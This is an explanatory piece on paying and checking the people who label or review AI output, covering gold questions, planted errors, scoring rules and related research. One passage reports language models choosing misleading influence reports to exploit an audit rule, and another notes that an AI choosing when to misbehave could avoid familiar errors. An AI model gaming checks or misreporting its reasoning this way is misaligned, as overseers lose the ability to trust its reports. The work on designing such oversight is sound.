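The company can find such questions cheaply by running a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and taking those on which the model's prediction is furthest from 50–50. Experts can then filter the list. On most of six preference datasets, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of pairs when only the 10% of pairs with the most confident predictions were counted.

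They then tested the second criterion on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of AI answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the other pairs. For the other 45, the gold questions included a line identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select. The table shows average accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

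| Type of gold question | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold questions that blended in separated good labellers from poor ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each arm, the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The experiment measures how well gold questions identify good labellers. Because everyone was offered the same bonus, we can't tell from it whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

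The two criteria also conflict. The pairs with the most certain answers are usually the easiest, so a labeller who glances at each pair, answers the obvious ones and guesses at the rest may pass. Using a reward model to select the pairs also makes it harder to catch labellers who copy a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot will probably get the same clear-cut pairs right.

### Checking people who may reasonably disagree

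Many preference pairs have no clear answer. For these, Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest *self-consistency monitoring*, in which the company shows a labeller some pairs twice and checks whether the two answers match. Each labeller is compared with themselves instead of with an expert, so differences of taste between people don't affect the check.

Let η be the share of pairs that a labeller in their model examines rather than settling by coin-flip. Under either method, the chance of passing one check is

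(1 + cη)/2,

where c measures how much a check reveals about attention. When an expert does the checking, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), with p and p_e the probabilities that an attentive labeller and the expert choose the first answer. When the labeller sees a pair twice, c is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that an attentive labeller's second answer is no better than a guess.

The number of checks needed to estimate η with a given precision is roughly proportional to 1/c². If labeller and expert each favour the first answer with probability 60%, c is 0.04 for checks against the expert. If attentive labellers repeat their own answer 99% of the time, δ is 0.02 and c is 0.98 for repeated pairs. Asking the expert then takes about 600 times as many checks as repeating pairs. On pairs where both probabilities are 95%, c is 0.81 for the expert, and asking the expert takes only about 1.5 times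 as many checks.

The value of c also determines how steeply pay must rise with the share of checks passed. A risk-neutral labeller chooses the level of attention the company wants if that rate is 2/c times the cost of a little more attention. The multiple is 50 when c is 0.04 and about 2 when c is 0.98. With expert checks on close calls, a few lucky or unlucky matches would change a labeller's pay a lot, and limited liability may rule out such a contract. In simulations with δ set at 0.02, self-consistency monitoring generally left the company better off than expert checks, especially on the dataset where most pairs were close calls.

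The advantage depends on inattentive labellers choosing at random. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier choice without reading either answer, and so will one who copies from a chatbot that makes the same choice both times. Swapping the order of the two answers would catch someone who always picks the first, but not these two. Labellers may also remember a pair, and a company that pays for consistency gives them a reason to repeat a choice they have come to doubt. Self-consistency works better as a supplement to gold questions than as a replacement for them.

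### Paying people to admit doubt

When an overseer has to answer every question, the principal can't tell whether they knew an answer or guessed. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou's *Double or Nothing* (2016) adds an option to skip, and ties pay to the gold questions so that people answer only when they are confident. In its simplest form, the worker starts with a sum of money. Each right answer on a gold question doubles it, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. If the worker believes an answer is right with probability p, giving it multiplies their expected payment by 2p when the question is gold, so answering raises the expected payment when p is above one half. For a different confidence threshold T, the principal multiplies the sum by 1/T for each right answer instead of by 2.

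Adding 1 for a right answer and subtracting 1 for a wrong one would give the same threshold, so a worker should still answer when p is above one half. But a worker who skipped nine gold questions and got one wrong would keep most of the starting sum. Shah and Zhou rule this out with a "no-free-lunch" axiom, under which anyone who gets every gold question they attempt wrong receives only the minimum payment. Their scheme is the only one for its setting that satisfies the axiom, according to *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015).

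The multiplying rule is less good at paying for effort. Suppose the reviewer in the running example faces ten gold questions and a threshold of 85%. Approving everything is right only 80% of the time, so a reviewer who hasn't looked at the outputs does best to skip every question and keep the starting sum. A careful reviewer who is 90% sure of every verdict expects 1.77 times that sum ((0.9/0.85) to the tenth power). To cover an effort cost of 50, the starting sum must be at least 65. The principal would then pay 65 to someone who did nothing, and a careful reviewer would get nothing 65% of the time. The rule makes more sense where looking at an item takes little effort and the main problem is that people guess when they are unsure.

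Shah and colleagues apply the same idea to multiple-choice questions where workers can tick every option that might be right. One worker may be unsure whether a photograph shows a cheetah or a leopard, and another whether it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each must pick one, they may say "leopard" and "jaguar", but if they can tick two, their answers together point to the cheetah.

Here the payment starts at its maximum and falls by a fixed percentage, ρ, for every wrong option ticked on a gold question. A worker who leaves the right option unticked on any gold question gets only the minimum payment. If ρ is 10%, a worker who gives one option an 85% chance of being right and another 15% can expect 85% of the variable payment by ticking only the first and 90% by ticking both. A worker who ticks all four options on ten gold questions gets about 4% of it.

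Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make people tick exactly the options they think have any chance of being correct, because some chances are too small to be worth the cost of a tick. They then assume that people treat any probability below ρ as zero. Under that assumption, their rule is incentive compatible, and it pays less than any other incentive-compatible rule to someone who ticks everything. They also report preliminary experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, that supported the basic ideas behind the scheme.

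### Checks that depend on the report

All these calculations assume that overseers can't influence whether the principal checks an item. In practice, a principal may well check some reports more closely than others. A rejected output needs more work anyway, so someone will probably look at it again, while an approved one goes straight into use.

Suppose the principal checks every rejection but only one approval in a hundred, and fines the reviewer 5 for each error found. A careful reviewer in the running example sees what looks like a flaw. Because most outputs are fine and the reviewer sometimes errs, there is a 69% chance that the flaw is real. The expected fine is 1.54 for rejecting the output and about 0.03 for approving it, so the reviewer does better by approving an output that is probably flawed. If the principal instead checked one item in ten whatever the verdict, the expected fines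 would be 0.15 for rejecting and 0.35 for approving, and the reviewer would do better by reporting the flaw.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with language models as the reporters and no human participants. A model answers a question and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. To check a report, the verifier changes one part at a time and sees how often the answer changes. Each test takes several queries to the model, so the verifier can check only some parts.

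The score for a checked part is minus the squared difference between the report and the test result. This is a proper scoring rule, so a truthful report gets the best expected score if the verifier checks every part with a fixed probability. But three trials per part give only a noisy estimate, so even a truthful report loses a little when checked. If the verifier checks parts in proportion to their reported importance, a model can avoid that loss by reporting zero importance.

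A simulated reporter that always chose the best-paying report denied influence for 36.9% of the parts that had it and reported the other 63.1% truthfully. When a bonus was added for each reported part that the verifier checked, the reporter instead claimed influence for parts that had none. When checks did not depend on the report, all of its reports were truthful. Choosing a tenth of the checks without regard to the report made about 98% of its reports truthful.

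The researchers also gave five commercial language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose suppression under proportional checks and truth under report-independent checks. They adapted much less when they saw only a description of the checking rule. This suggests that a badly designed rule may do little harm until reporters work out how to exploit it, as paid overseers with months of experience might.

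The 10% figure doesn't apply to other settings. In the example with the reviewer, the principal would have to check at least 44% of approvals to make rejecting the doubtful output cheaper for the reviewer than approving it. The direction of the distortion also depends on the payment. If a right verdict earned a bonus of 5 as well as avoiding the fine, a reviewer 69% sure of a flaw would expect to gain from a check, and so would reject the output.

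A principal can still give risky items extra scrutiny, as long as it selects them by factors the overseer doesn't control, such as the output's topic or the harm an error could do. The principal can also recheck every rejection for quality control and base pay only on a separate random sample.

### What gold questions cost

If an expert's answer costs 5, ten gold questions cost 50 to prepare, as much as the labeller's effort on the whole batch of 100. If 50 labellers answer the same gold questions, the preparation cost falls to 1 per labeller. Each labeller still spends a tenth of their time on questions whose answers the principal already has.

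Sharing the cost this way makes the gold questions easier to recognise. Everyone gets the same gold questions, while an ordinary pair may go to only one or two people, so labellers can identify the gold questions by comparing batches. Someone who knows which ten pairs are gold can examine those for 5, guess on the other 90 and still pass 93% of the time. With a bonus of 60, this leaves about 51 on average after effort, compared with about 6 for honest work. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite work by Checco and others (2018) on such attacks.

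Principals can retire gold questions after a few uses, send ordinary items to several people so that overlap reveals less about which questions are gold, or rely more on spot checks. They can also automate the production of gold questions, for example with a method that Oleson and others proposed in 2011 and that Liu, Cai and colleagues mention. It alters items that already have labels, and people audit the results to decide which alterations to use.

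None of these remedies supplies a correct answer to questions on which careful people disagree. Using only clear-cut gold questions tests attention but reveals little about labellers' judgement on difficult items. If the principal adds contested questions, labellers with unusual but sincere views will lose bonuses, and the rest will learn to predict what the principal thinks. A company that collects preferences to find out what people want could then end up paying labellers to repeat its own opinions.

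## Planted errors for reviewers of an AI that is usually right

Careful review becomes harder to pay for as the AI under review improves. Suppose the effort of reading one output is worth 0.50 to a reviewer. The effort per error is then worth 5 if one output in ten contains an error, and 500 if one in a thousand does. A principal who pays for each error found must therefore offer far more per error when errors are rarer, even though reading each output takes the same work.

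Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon formalised this problem in 2025 and call it the *human-AI contracting paradox*. A firm may want human review but find it too expensive to motivate. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where both teach, a rational firm might instead delay adopting the AI, run it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Review costs less if the AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people can then concentrate on those. Cachon adds in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection quicker or easier will help.

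*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the surplus pay needed to prevent shirking.

### How fast pay has to rise

Yin, Su and Li (2026) calculate how quickly the cost grows in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI proposes an answer that is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and corrects a wrong answer with probability q(e). The final output is therefore right with probability 1 − p + pq(e). A reviewer who makes no effort submits the AI's answer unchanged.

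Suppose the principal pays R for each right output. A little more effort raises the chance of a right output at the rate pq'(e) and raises the cost at the rate c'(e), so a risk-neutral reviewer stops where

Rpq'(e) = c'(e).

If p halves, R must double to get the same effort from the reviewer. The principal also pays R on almost every output, because almost every output is right whatever the reviewer does. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay is linear in the number of right outputs, expected pay per output must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the principal wants.

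In the simplest example, a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a share q(e) = e of the AI's errors, at a cost of c(e) = e²/2. An effort of 0.8 therefore catches 80% of the errors and costs the reviewer 0.32. To induce that effort, the payment R for each output that is right after review has to be 0.8/p, where p is the AI's error rate. At an error rate of 10%, R is 8 and 98% of outputs are right after review, so expected pay is 7.84 per output. At an error rate of 1%, R is 80 and expected pay is 79.84, about 250 times the cost of the effort.

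A second theorem covers any rule that bases pay on which outputs were right, as long as an extra right output never lowers pay. Such rules include pass marks, agreement with colleagues, and gold questions drawn from ordinary work, where the AI errs no more often than usual. For risk-neutral reviewers, expected pay must be at least C log(1/p), where p is the error rate. This bound rises without limit as p approaches zero, but slowly, doubling when p falls from 10% to 1%.

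### Ways around the theorems

Both results assume that the reviewer's pay can't be negative. If the reviewer puts down a deposit, the principal can subtract a constant from every payment without changing the incentive. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer in the example could earn 0.48 for a right output and lose 7.52 for a wrong one. Expected pay is then 0.32, just enough to cover the effort. At 1%, the reviewer would still earn 0.48 for a right output but would lose 79.52 for a wrong one. A deposit therefore stops the wage bill from rising, but the sum at risk grows in proportion to 1/p, and few reviewers could afford to stake 80 on each output.

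The proof of the second theorem also uses the same payment rule at every error rate. A principal who can change the rule as the AI improves could base each payment on a larger batch, much as Bohren and Kravitz suggest for image screening. If the reviewer in the example is paid only when a whole batch is right, batches of 10 at a 10% error rate and 100 at a 1% error rate both bring expected pay down to about 0.80 per output. But the principal must then check every output in the batch, and a reviewer who works as hard as the principal wants still loses the whole payment 18% of the time.

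Another option is to pay for corrections. The theorems cover payment rules that depend only on whether the final output is right, which pay a reviewer the same for fixing an error as for passing on a good answer. If the error rate is p and the principal pays 0.8/p for each real error the reviewer corrects and nothing otherwise, expected pay is 0.64 per output at any error rate. But the payment for each correction is 80 when the error rate is 1% and 8,000 when it is 0.01%. At the lower rate, a reviewer would handle an average of 12,500 outputs between payments.

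Such a prize also works only if reviewers know roughly how often the AI errs. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who overrate the AI and so put in too little effort. Over some range of capability in the model, a more capable AI then makes the joint result worse.

### Planting errors at a chosen rate

Yin and colleagues propose that the principal plant errors for reviewers to find. For each task, with probability ρ, the principal replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one. Yin and colleagues call the altered tasks *sentinel tasks*. Reviewers know ρ but not which answers the principal has changed. They choose how much effort to make, submit their answers and receive a bonus b for each planted error they correct.

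Effort now raises the chance of a bonus at the rate ρq'(e). If μ(b) is the value of the bonus to the reviewer, which may be less than proportional to b for someone who dislikes risk, the reviewer stops where

ρμ(b)q'(e) = c'(e).

Reviewers' effort and expected pay no longer depend on the AI's own error rate. Because reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, they make the same effort on every item. In the example, planting errors in 10% of items and paying 8 for each one caught gives an effort of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Expected pay is 0.1 × 8 × 0.8 = 0.64, whether the AI errs 10% of the time or 1%.

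| How the principal pays for an effort of 0.8 | Expected pay per output at 10% errors | Expected pay per output at 1% errors | Largest single prize or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each right output | 7.84 | 79.84 | 8, rising to 80 |
| For each right output, with a deposit | 0.32 | 0.32 | 7.52, rising to 79.52 |
| For a batch with no errors (10 outputs, then 100) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 9.60, rising to 97.50 |
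| For each real error corrected | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8, rising to 80 |
| For each planted error corrected | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8 at both rates |

Planting errors thus helps mainly by keeping prizes small and frequent. The table leaves out what the principal spends on checks and planted errors. If a plausible error costs 5 to make, planting one in every ten items adds 0.50 per item.

Yin and colleagues also work out how many errors to plant when using a fixed labelling budget to estimate an average, such as a politician's approval rating. Planting more errors makes the labels more careful but leaves fewer useful ones. With a base payment of 1 per item, a bonus of 8 and a negligible cost of making planted errors, their formula gives a planting rate of about 11%.

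They tested the method on survey answers about the 2020 US election and on data about protein structure. It needed about 80% less money than competing methods to reach the same precision on the survey answers, and about 70% less on the protein data. But the workers were simulated and behaved as the model assumes. In a further test, the method still gave more precise results than its competitors when the simulated workers valued the bonus at only 25% to 75% of what the principal expected.

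The size of the savings is less certain. The algorithm printed in the paper includes the base payment and the cost of plants but omits the bonuses, which cost as much as the base payment under the paper's formulas. If the simulations followed that algorithm, counting the bonuses would reduce the savings to roughly 60% and 40% where plants are cheap.

### When reviewers only approve or reject

In the model, a reviewer has to supply the right answer to earn the bonus. But the reviewer in the running example only approves or rejects, so they could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The principal therefore has to include good outputs as well as planted errors among the gold items, and pay for correct verdicts on both.

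Suppose half the gold items contain errors and careful work is still right 90% of the time. Approving everything is then right only 50% of the time, down from 80%, and rejecting everything is also right 50% of the time. With one item in ten checked, the bonus needed to make careful work worthwhile falls from 50 to 12.50, and expected pay per item falls from 4.50 to about 1.13. An even split costs the least. If 70% of the gold items contained errors, rejecting everything would be right 70% of the time, and expected pay would have to be 2.25 per item.

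Planting errors also helps when 95% of the AI's outputs are fine and no bonus on ordinary items could make careful review profitable. On a set of gold items split evenly between correct outputs and planted errors, careful reviewers are right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for those who approve everything.

This advantage comes with more false alarms. Only gold items affect pay, and half of them are flawed, so a reviewer does best to treat every output as if it had an even chance of being flawed. A slight suspicion is then enough to reject an output, although 95% of ordinary outputs are fine. Even a reviewer who stays 90% accurate on both good and flawed outputs would reject 14 ordinary outputs in 100, of which 9 or 10 would be fine. The principal must either have someone recheck rejections or pay more for correct approvals, and the higher pay makes rubber-stamping more attractive.

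### Arranged misconduct and forced errors

The idea of giving an inspector something to find predates AI review. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to pay someone whose observations are private and take effort. In the opening example of Rahman's 2010 working paper, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will make whichever report earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

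Ann solves this by taking money from the till now and then without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage. Nobody has to check his count, because Ann already knows what he should find.

Rahman gives the payments for a more general case with a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability m and to shirk otherwise. Robinson earns 1/m for a correct report of work and 1/(1 − m) for a correct report of shirking. If Robinson checks, he earns 2 on average but puts in effort worth 1, which leaves him with 1. If he always gives the same report without checking, he also earns 1 on average, whichever report it is. Checking therefore pays as well as guessing, and slightly larger payments would make it pay better.

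These payments give more weight to rarer reports. Similar weighting would lower the cost of care in the running example even without planted errors. Since 20% of outputs are flawed, the principal could pay four times as much for a correct rejection as for a correct approval, or about 31 compared with 8 when one item in ten is checked. Expected pay would again be about 1.13. If only 1% of outputs had errors, however, the bonus for a correct rejection would have to be about 625, and planting errors makes such large bonuses unnecessary.

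Friday produces nothing when the owner tells him to shirk. The owner can give that instruction less often, but Robinson's payment for catching the shirking then grows without limit. Rahman suggests asking for a harmless deviation instead, such as wearing different-coloured socks. A wrong AI answer shown only to a reviewer is similarly harmless, as long as nobody uses it.

The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, because both can then avoid effort. An employee who prepares planted errors could likewise tip off the reviewers. The owner must also be able to prove later what the secret instruction was. For planted errors, a sealed record made before the review would provide that proof and prevent a principal from denying that an error was planted to avoid paying the bonus.

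The blockchain project Truebit faced the same problem in a market with no employer. Its *solvers* run computations for a fee, and *verifiers* look for mistakes. If solvers are always right, verifiers find nothing to challenge and stop checking, and solvers can then cheat. In 2015, Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two colleagues pointed out that participants in the Ethereum blockchain may have no reason to verify blocks they didn't create. This is known as the *verifier's dilemma*.

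Teutsch and Reitwießner's *A Scalable Verification Solution For Blockchains* (2017) combines a way of settling disputes with financial incentives. These include *forced errors*, in which the system occasionally rewards a solver for submitting a wrong answer so that verifiers have something to find. A share of each task's fee goes into a jackpot that pays the verifiers who find these errors (*Bootstrapping a stable computation token*, 2019). If one task in a thousand contained a forced error and checking each task cost 1, a lone verifier would need a jackpot of at least 1,000 to break even.

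A prize that large attracts people who want it without doing the work. A solver could tip off a friend, or one verifier could pose as several. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* discourages posing as several verifiers by halving the total reward for each additional verifier, so someone who poses as two people earns half as much. Honest verifiers also earn less when others turn up, and they have to guess how many will. A later variant of Truebit's design drops forced errors and requires solvers to prove that they did the computation themselves.

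### Attention to rare faults

The models treat missed errors as the result of a choice about effort, but people also miss rare things when they are trying to find them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original laboratory result by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) says that well below 1% of images contain a target in airport baggage checks and cancer screening. Training doesn't remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

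People miss rare targets partly because they adjust to what they usually see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there and are more reluctant to report a target. They find fewer targets and also raise fewer false alarms.

Airports respond with *threat image projection*, which adds X-ray pictures of bombs, guns and knives to some images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require it and that employers also use the results to identify officers who miss too many threats. Threat image projection is the closest large-scale precedent for planting errors in AI output, though officers are motivated to avoid a bad record rather than to earn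 a bonus for each threat they find.

Experiments only partly support planting errors as a cure for inattention. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found more rare targets only when the experimenters inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done. This also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting targets in simulated breast screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. A principal who can afford a second reviewer may therefore gain little from planting errors to keep reviewers attentive.

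A larger bonus may not make up for fewer planted errors either. In Yin and colleagues' formula, a risk-neutral reviewer responds only to the product of the planting rate and the bonus, so planting errors in one item in a hundred with a bonus of 80 works as well as planting them in one in ten with a bonus of 8. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that a target's frequency mattered more than its reward when the two conflicted. This suggests that a principal should plant more errors before raising the bonus.

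The direct evidence that better AI makes people less careful is well known but limited. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Some had an AI described as 85% accurate, some had one described as 75% accurate, and some had no AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed its advice more readily. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the working paper that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the better AI, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none, so accuracy barely differed. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several phrases as well as in the accuracy figure, and that a key result was barely statistically significant.

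Collins draws a different lesson from the experiment. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters made its decisions worse. Planted errors could have made them read more closely, but closer reading helps only if people can tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Before paying reviewers to read more closely, a principal should find out whether a careful reviewer makes better decisions than the AI alone.

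### Objections to planting

Reviewers who can recognise planted errors will save their effort for them. Yin and colleagues show that a reviewer's effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be a plant. If they put that chance at 8% when it is really 10%, effort in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If half the plants are obvious, the reviewer can collect those bonuses with little effort, and the chance that any other item is a plant falls to about 5%, which lowers effort on those items to 0.42.

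Their preferred remedy is to reuse the AI's own past mistakes that people corrected, so the planted errors look exactly like real ones. But the collection contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. Reviewers who train on it may become good at finding familiar errors while still missing the kinds that have always gone unnoticed. An AI that chose when to misbehave would have reason to avoid the familiar kinds.

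Artificial errors are easier to produce in quantity but harder to calibrate. If the principal changes an estimated price by 1%, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept it, while a 500% change is obvious without any checking. Yin and colleagues argue that somewhat unnatural errors can still work if finding them takes the same close reading as finding natural ones. In proofreading, for example, most of the work is finding mistakes rather than correcting them.

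A more serious risk is that planted errors reach users. Suppose an AI with a 1% error rate produces 1,000 outputs, 10% of them are altered, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. The reviewers will miss about 20 planted errors and only about 2 real ones. If the planted errors they miss aren't removed some other way, the released work will contain about ten times as many errors as it would have without planting. The safest arrangement is to alter only the copy that the reviewer sees and release the original once a person has checked it. This is simple for labels or single documents but harder for code in a shared repository, where other people may build on the altered version before anyone restores the original.

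Planting errors also affects how reviewers see the AI and their employer. In the same example, about 11% of the outputs they see contain errors, so they may conclude that the AI is much worse than it is and distrust it elsewhere. In Qi and Wang's model, people who underrate an AI spend too much effort on each project and complete fewer projects. Reviewers can correct for this if they are told the planting rate, which the scheme of Yin and colleagues already requires.

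Announcing the tests also makes them less like entrapment. Rahman cites police "integrity tests" in which investigators dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in. Reviewers who know that tests exist, how often they occur and what depends on the results, by contrast, have agreed to be tested. They also need a way to contest results, because some outputs marked as flawed will be defensible, and a reviewer who loses pay over one has good reason to think the scheme is rigged.

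## Paying for stated probabilities with scoring rules

Some disputes over planted errors arise because the reviewer was unsure about the output, and an approve-or-reject button doesn't record that doubt. In the running example, a careful reviewer who thinks they see a flaw is right 69% of the time, while one who sees nothing wrong is right 97% of the time. If reviewers state the probability of a flaw, the principal can decide whether to have the output checked again. If a reliable second check costs 2 and a missed flaw costs 20, the check is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flaw is above 10%.

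Stated probabilities also help with the false alarms that planted errors cause. Suppose half the scored items contain errors, and a careful reviewer who sees an apparent flaw rightly reports a 90% chance that it is real. A principal who knows that only 5% of ordinary outputs are flawed can calculate that the same evidence in an ordinary output implies a 32% chance of a flaw. The principal couldn't make this correction from a bare rejection.

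Shah and colleagues proposed letting overseers tick several answers, but this shows their doubt only coarsely. To get probabilities, the principal can use a *scoring rule*, which bases payment on the stated probability and the true outcome. The rule is *proper* if people who care only about average pay do best by stating the probability they believe.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Let r be the reported probability of a flaw, and let x be 1 if the output has a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. Under the *quadratic rule*, also known as the Brier rule, the score is

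1 − (x − r)².

A reviewer who reports 0.7 scores 0.91 if there is a flaw and 0.51 if there isn't. If the reviewer believes the probability is p, the expected score is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term on the right, which is zero when r = p and lowers the score otherwise. The best report is therefore the true belief, and misstating it by ten percentage points lowers the score by 0.01.

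Under the *logarithmic rule*, the score is ln r if there is a flaw and ln(1 − r) if there isn't. This rule is also proper, but the loss from a confident mistake has no limit. A reviewer who reports 1% for an output that turns out to be flawed scores −4.6, and one who reports 0% scores minus infinity. The principal therefore has to forbid extreme reports and hold a deposit. Quadratic scores stay between 0 and 1, so they suit overseers who can't lose money.

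The outcome x can come from a gold question, a spot check or, in some schemes, colleagues' reports. Reviewers do best by predicting whichever result the principal uses to score them. If that is a spot check by an expert who misses half of all flaws, a reviewer who is 69% sure of a flaw should report about 35%.

### Paying for effort as well as honesty

A reviewer who knows that 20% of outputs are flawed can truthfully report 20% every time without looking at any of them, and expect a score of 0.84 (1 − 0.2 × 0.8). A careful reviewer reports 69% for 26 outputs in 100 and 3% for the other 74, and expects about 0.925. Looking therefore raises the expected score by 0.085. To cover an effort cost of 0.50 per item, the principal must multiply the score by about 5.9, or by 59 if only one item in ten is scored. With every item scored, the careful reviewer is then paid 5.43 per item on average and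 the uninformed one 4.93.

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) find the proper rule that gives the strongest incentive to look when payments must stay between zero and a cap. They measure this incentive as the difference in expected score between someone who looks and someone who doesn't. The best rule depends only on the average probability before anyone looks. For a given outcome, it makes one payment for any report above that average and another for any report below it.

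In the running example, a reviewer who reports more than 20% gets the full cap if the output is flawed and nothing if it is fine. One who reports less than 20% gets a quarter of the cap if the output is fine and nothing if it is flawed. A reviewer who hasn't looked expects 0.20 of the cap whichever they report, while a careful reviewer expects 0.36. The gain of 0.16 is nearly twice that of the quadratic rule, so a cap of 3.13 is enough.

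These are the same weighted bonuses for approvals and rejections that Rahman's contract suggested. The cheapest way to buy effort therefore pays only for a verdict, since a report of 25% earns as much as one of 95%. Li and colleagues point out that adding a small amount of a stricter rule restores the incentive to report an exact probability. The table shows the cost of each option when the principal scores every item and can't impose fines.

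| Rule | Cap needed, 20% of scored items flawed | Expected pay for care | Cap needed, 50% flawed | Expected pay for care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 5.87 | 5.43 | 3.13 | 2.84 |
| Weighted bonuses | 3.13 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Nine parts weighted bonuses, one part quadratic | 3.28 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.20 |

The mixture is cheap because it pays little for precision. If 20% of items are flawed, a reviewer who believes the probability is 69% but reports 49% loses about 0.01.

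The principal can use the quadratic rule without knowing how many outputs are flawed. But when the best rule would give an incentive of c per unit of the cap, the quadratic rule may give as little as c². Li and colleagues prove that no rule chosen without knowing the number of flawed outputs can guarantee more than 32c².

They began the work because standard scoring rules had failed in peer grading, where students judge an essay on several criteria. Suppose an output is judged on ten yes-or-no criteria, each equally likely to be yes or no. One reading costs 0.50 and has a 10% chance of settling each criterion. If the principal uses the best rule for each criterion and averages the scores, the cap must be 10. If the reviewer instead reads first and then chooses one criterion to be scored on, a cap of about 1.54 is enough, because the reading has a 65% chance of settling at least one criterion.

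A reviewer who can examine criteria one at a time might stop after the first clear answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies people who choose which tasks to work on. Li and colleagues describe the solution as a rule that requires several correct predictions instead of one.

### Risk aversion and lottery prizes

The proof for the quadratic rule assumes that people care only about average pay. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example with a maximum payment of 100. If an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success, reporting 75% pays 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%, and the principal will wrongly conclude that the analyst has no idea whether the project will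 succeed.

A principal who knows how much a person dislikes risk can adjust the payments to correct for it. Without that knowledge, the principal needs a rule that is proper at every degree of risk aversion. Liu and Saona prove that, in their model, any such rule whose payments depend on the report must essentially pay one fixed amount when the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a smaller one when it doesn't. The principal then learns only which side of 50% the belief lies on. When half the scored items are flawed, the weighted bonuses in the table have this form, so dislike of risk wouldn't distort those verdicts.

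Risk aversion has a less consistent effect on effort. In another of their examples, research raises the chance of a correct report from 50% to 75%. A risk-neutral person would spend up to 25% of the maximum payment on the research, and a moderately risk-averse person slightly more, about 26%. As risk aversion becomes extreme, the most a person would spend falls towards zero.

The principal can still obtain exact probabilities by paying in chances to win a prize. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes giving a person a fixed prize if their prediction error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and a smaller prize otherwise. If the error is (x − r)² and the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of winning the larger prize equals the quadratic score. Only two payments are possible, so anyone who prefers the larger one should maximise their chance of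 getting it, however much they dislike risk. For a risk-neutral reviewer in the running example, the larger prize would still have to be worth about 5.9 more than the smaller one to cover the effort.

### Telling people more about the incentives

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarised rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, participants saw the probability that a randomly selected urn was the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and had to state how likely it was, so they could simply repeat the number. All participants read that their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning an $8 prize. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learnt.

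| Information about the incentives | False reports | False reports when the true figure wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 21.7% | 20.3% |
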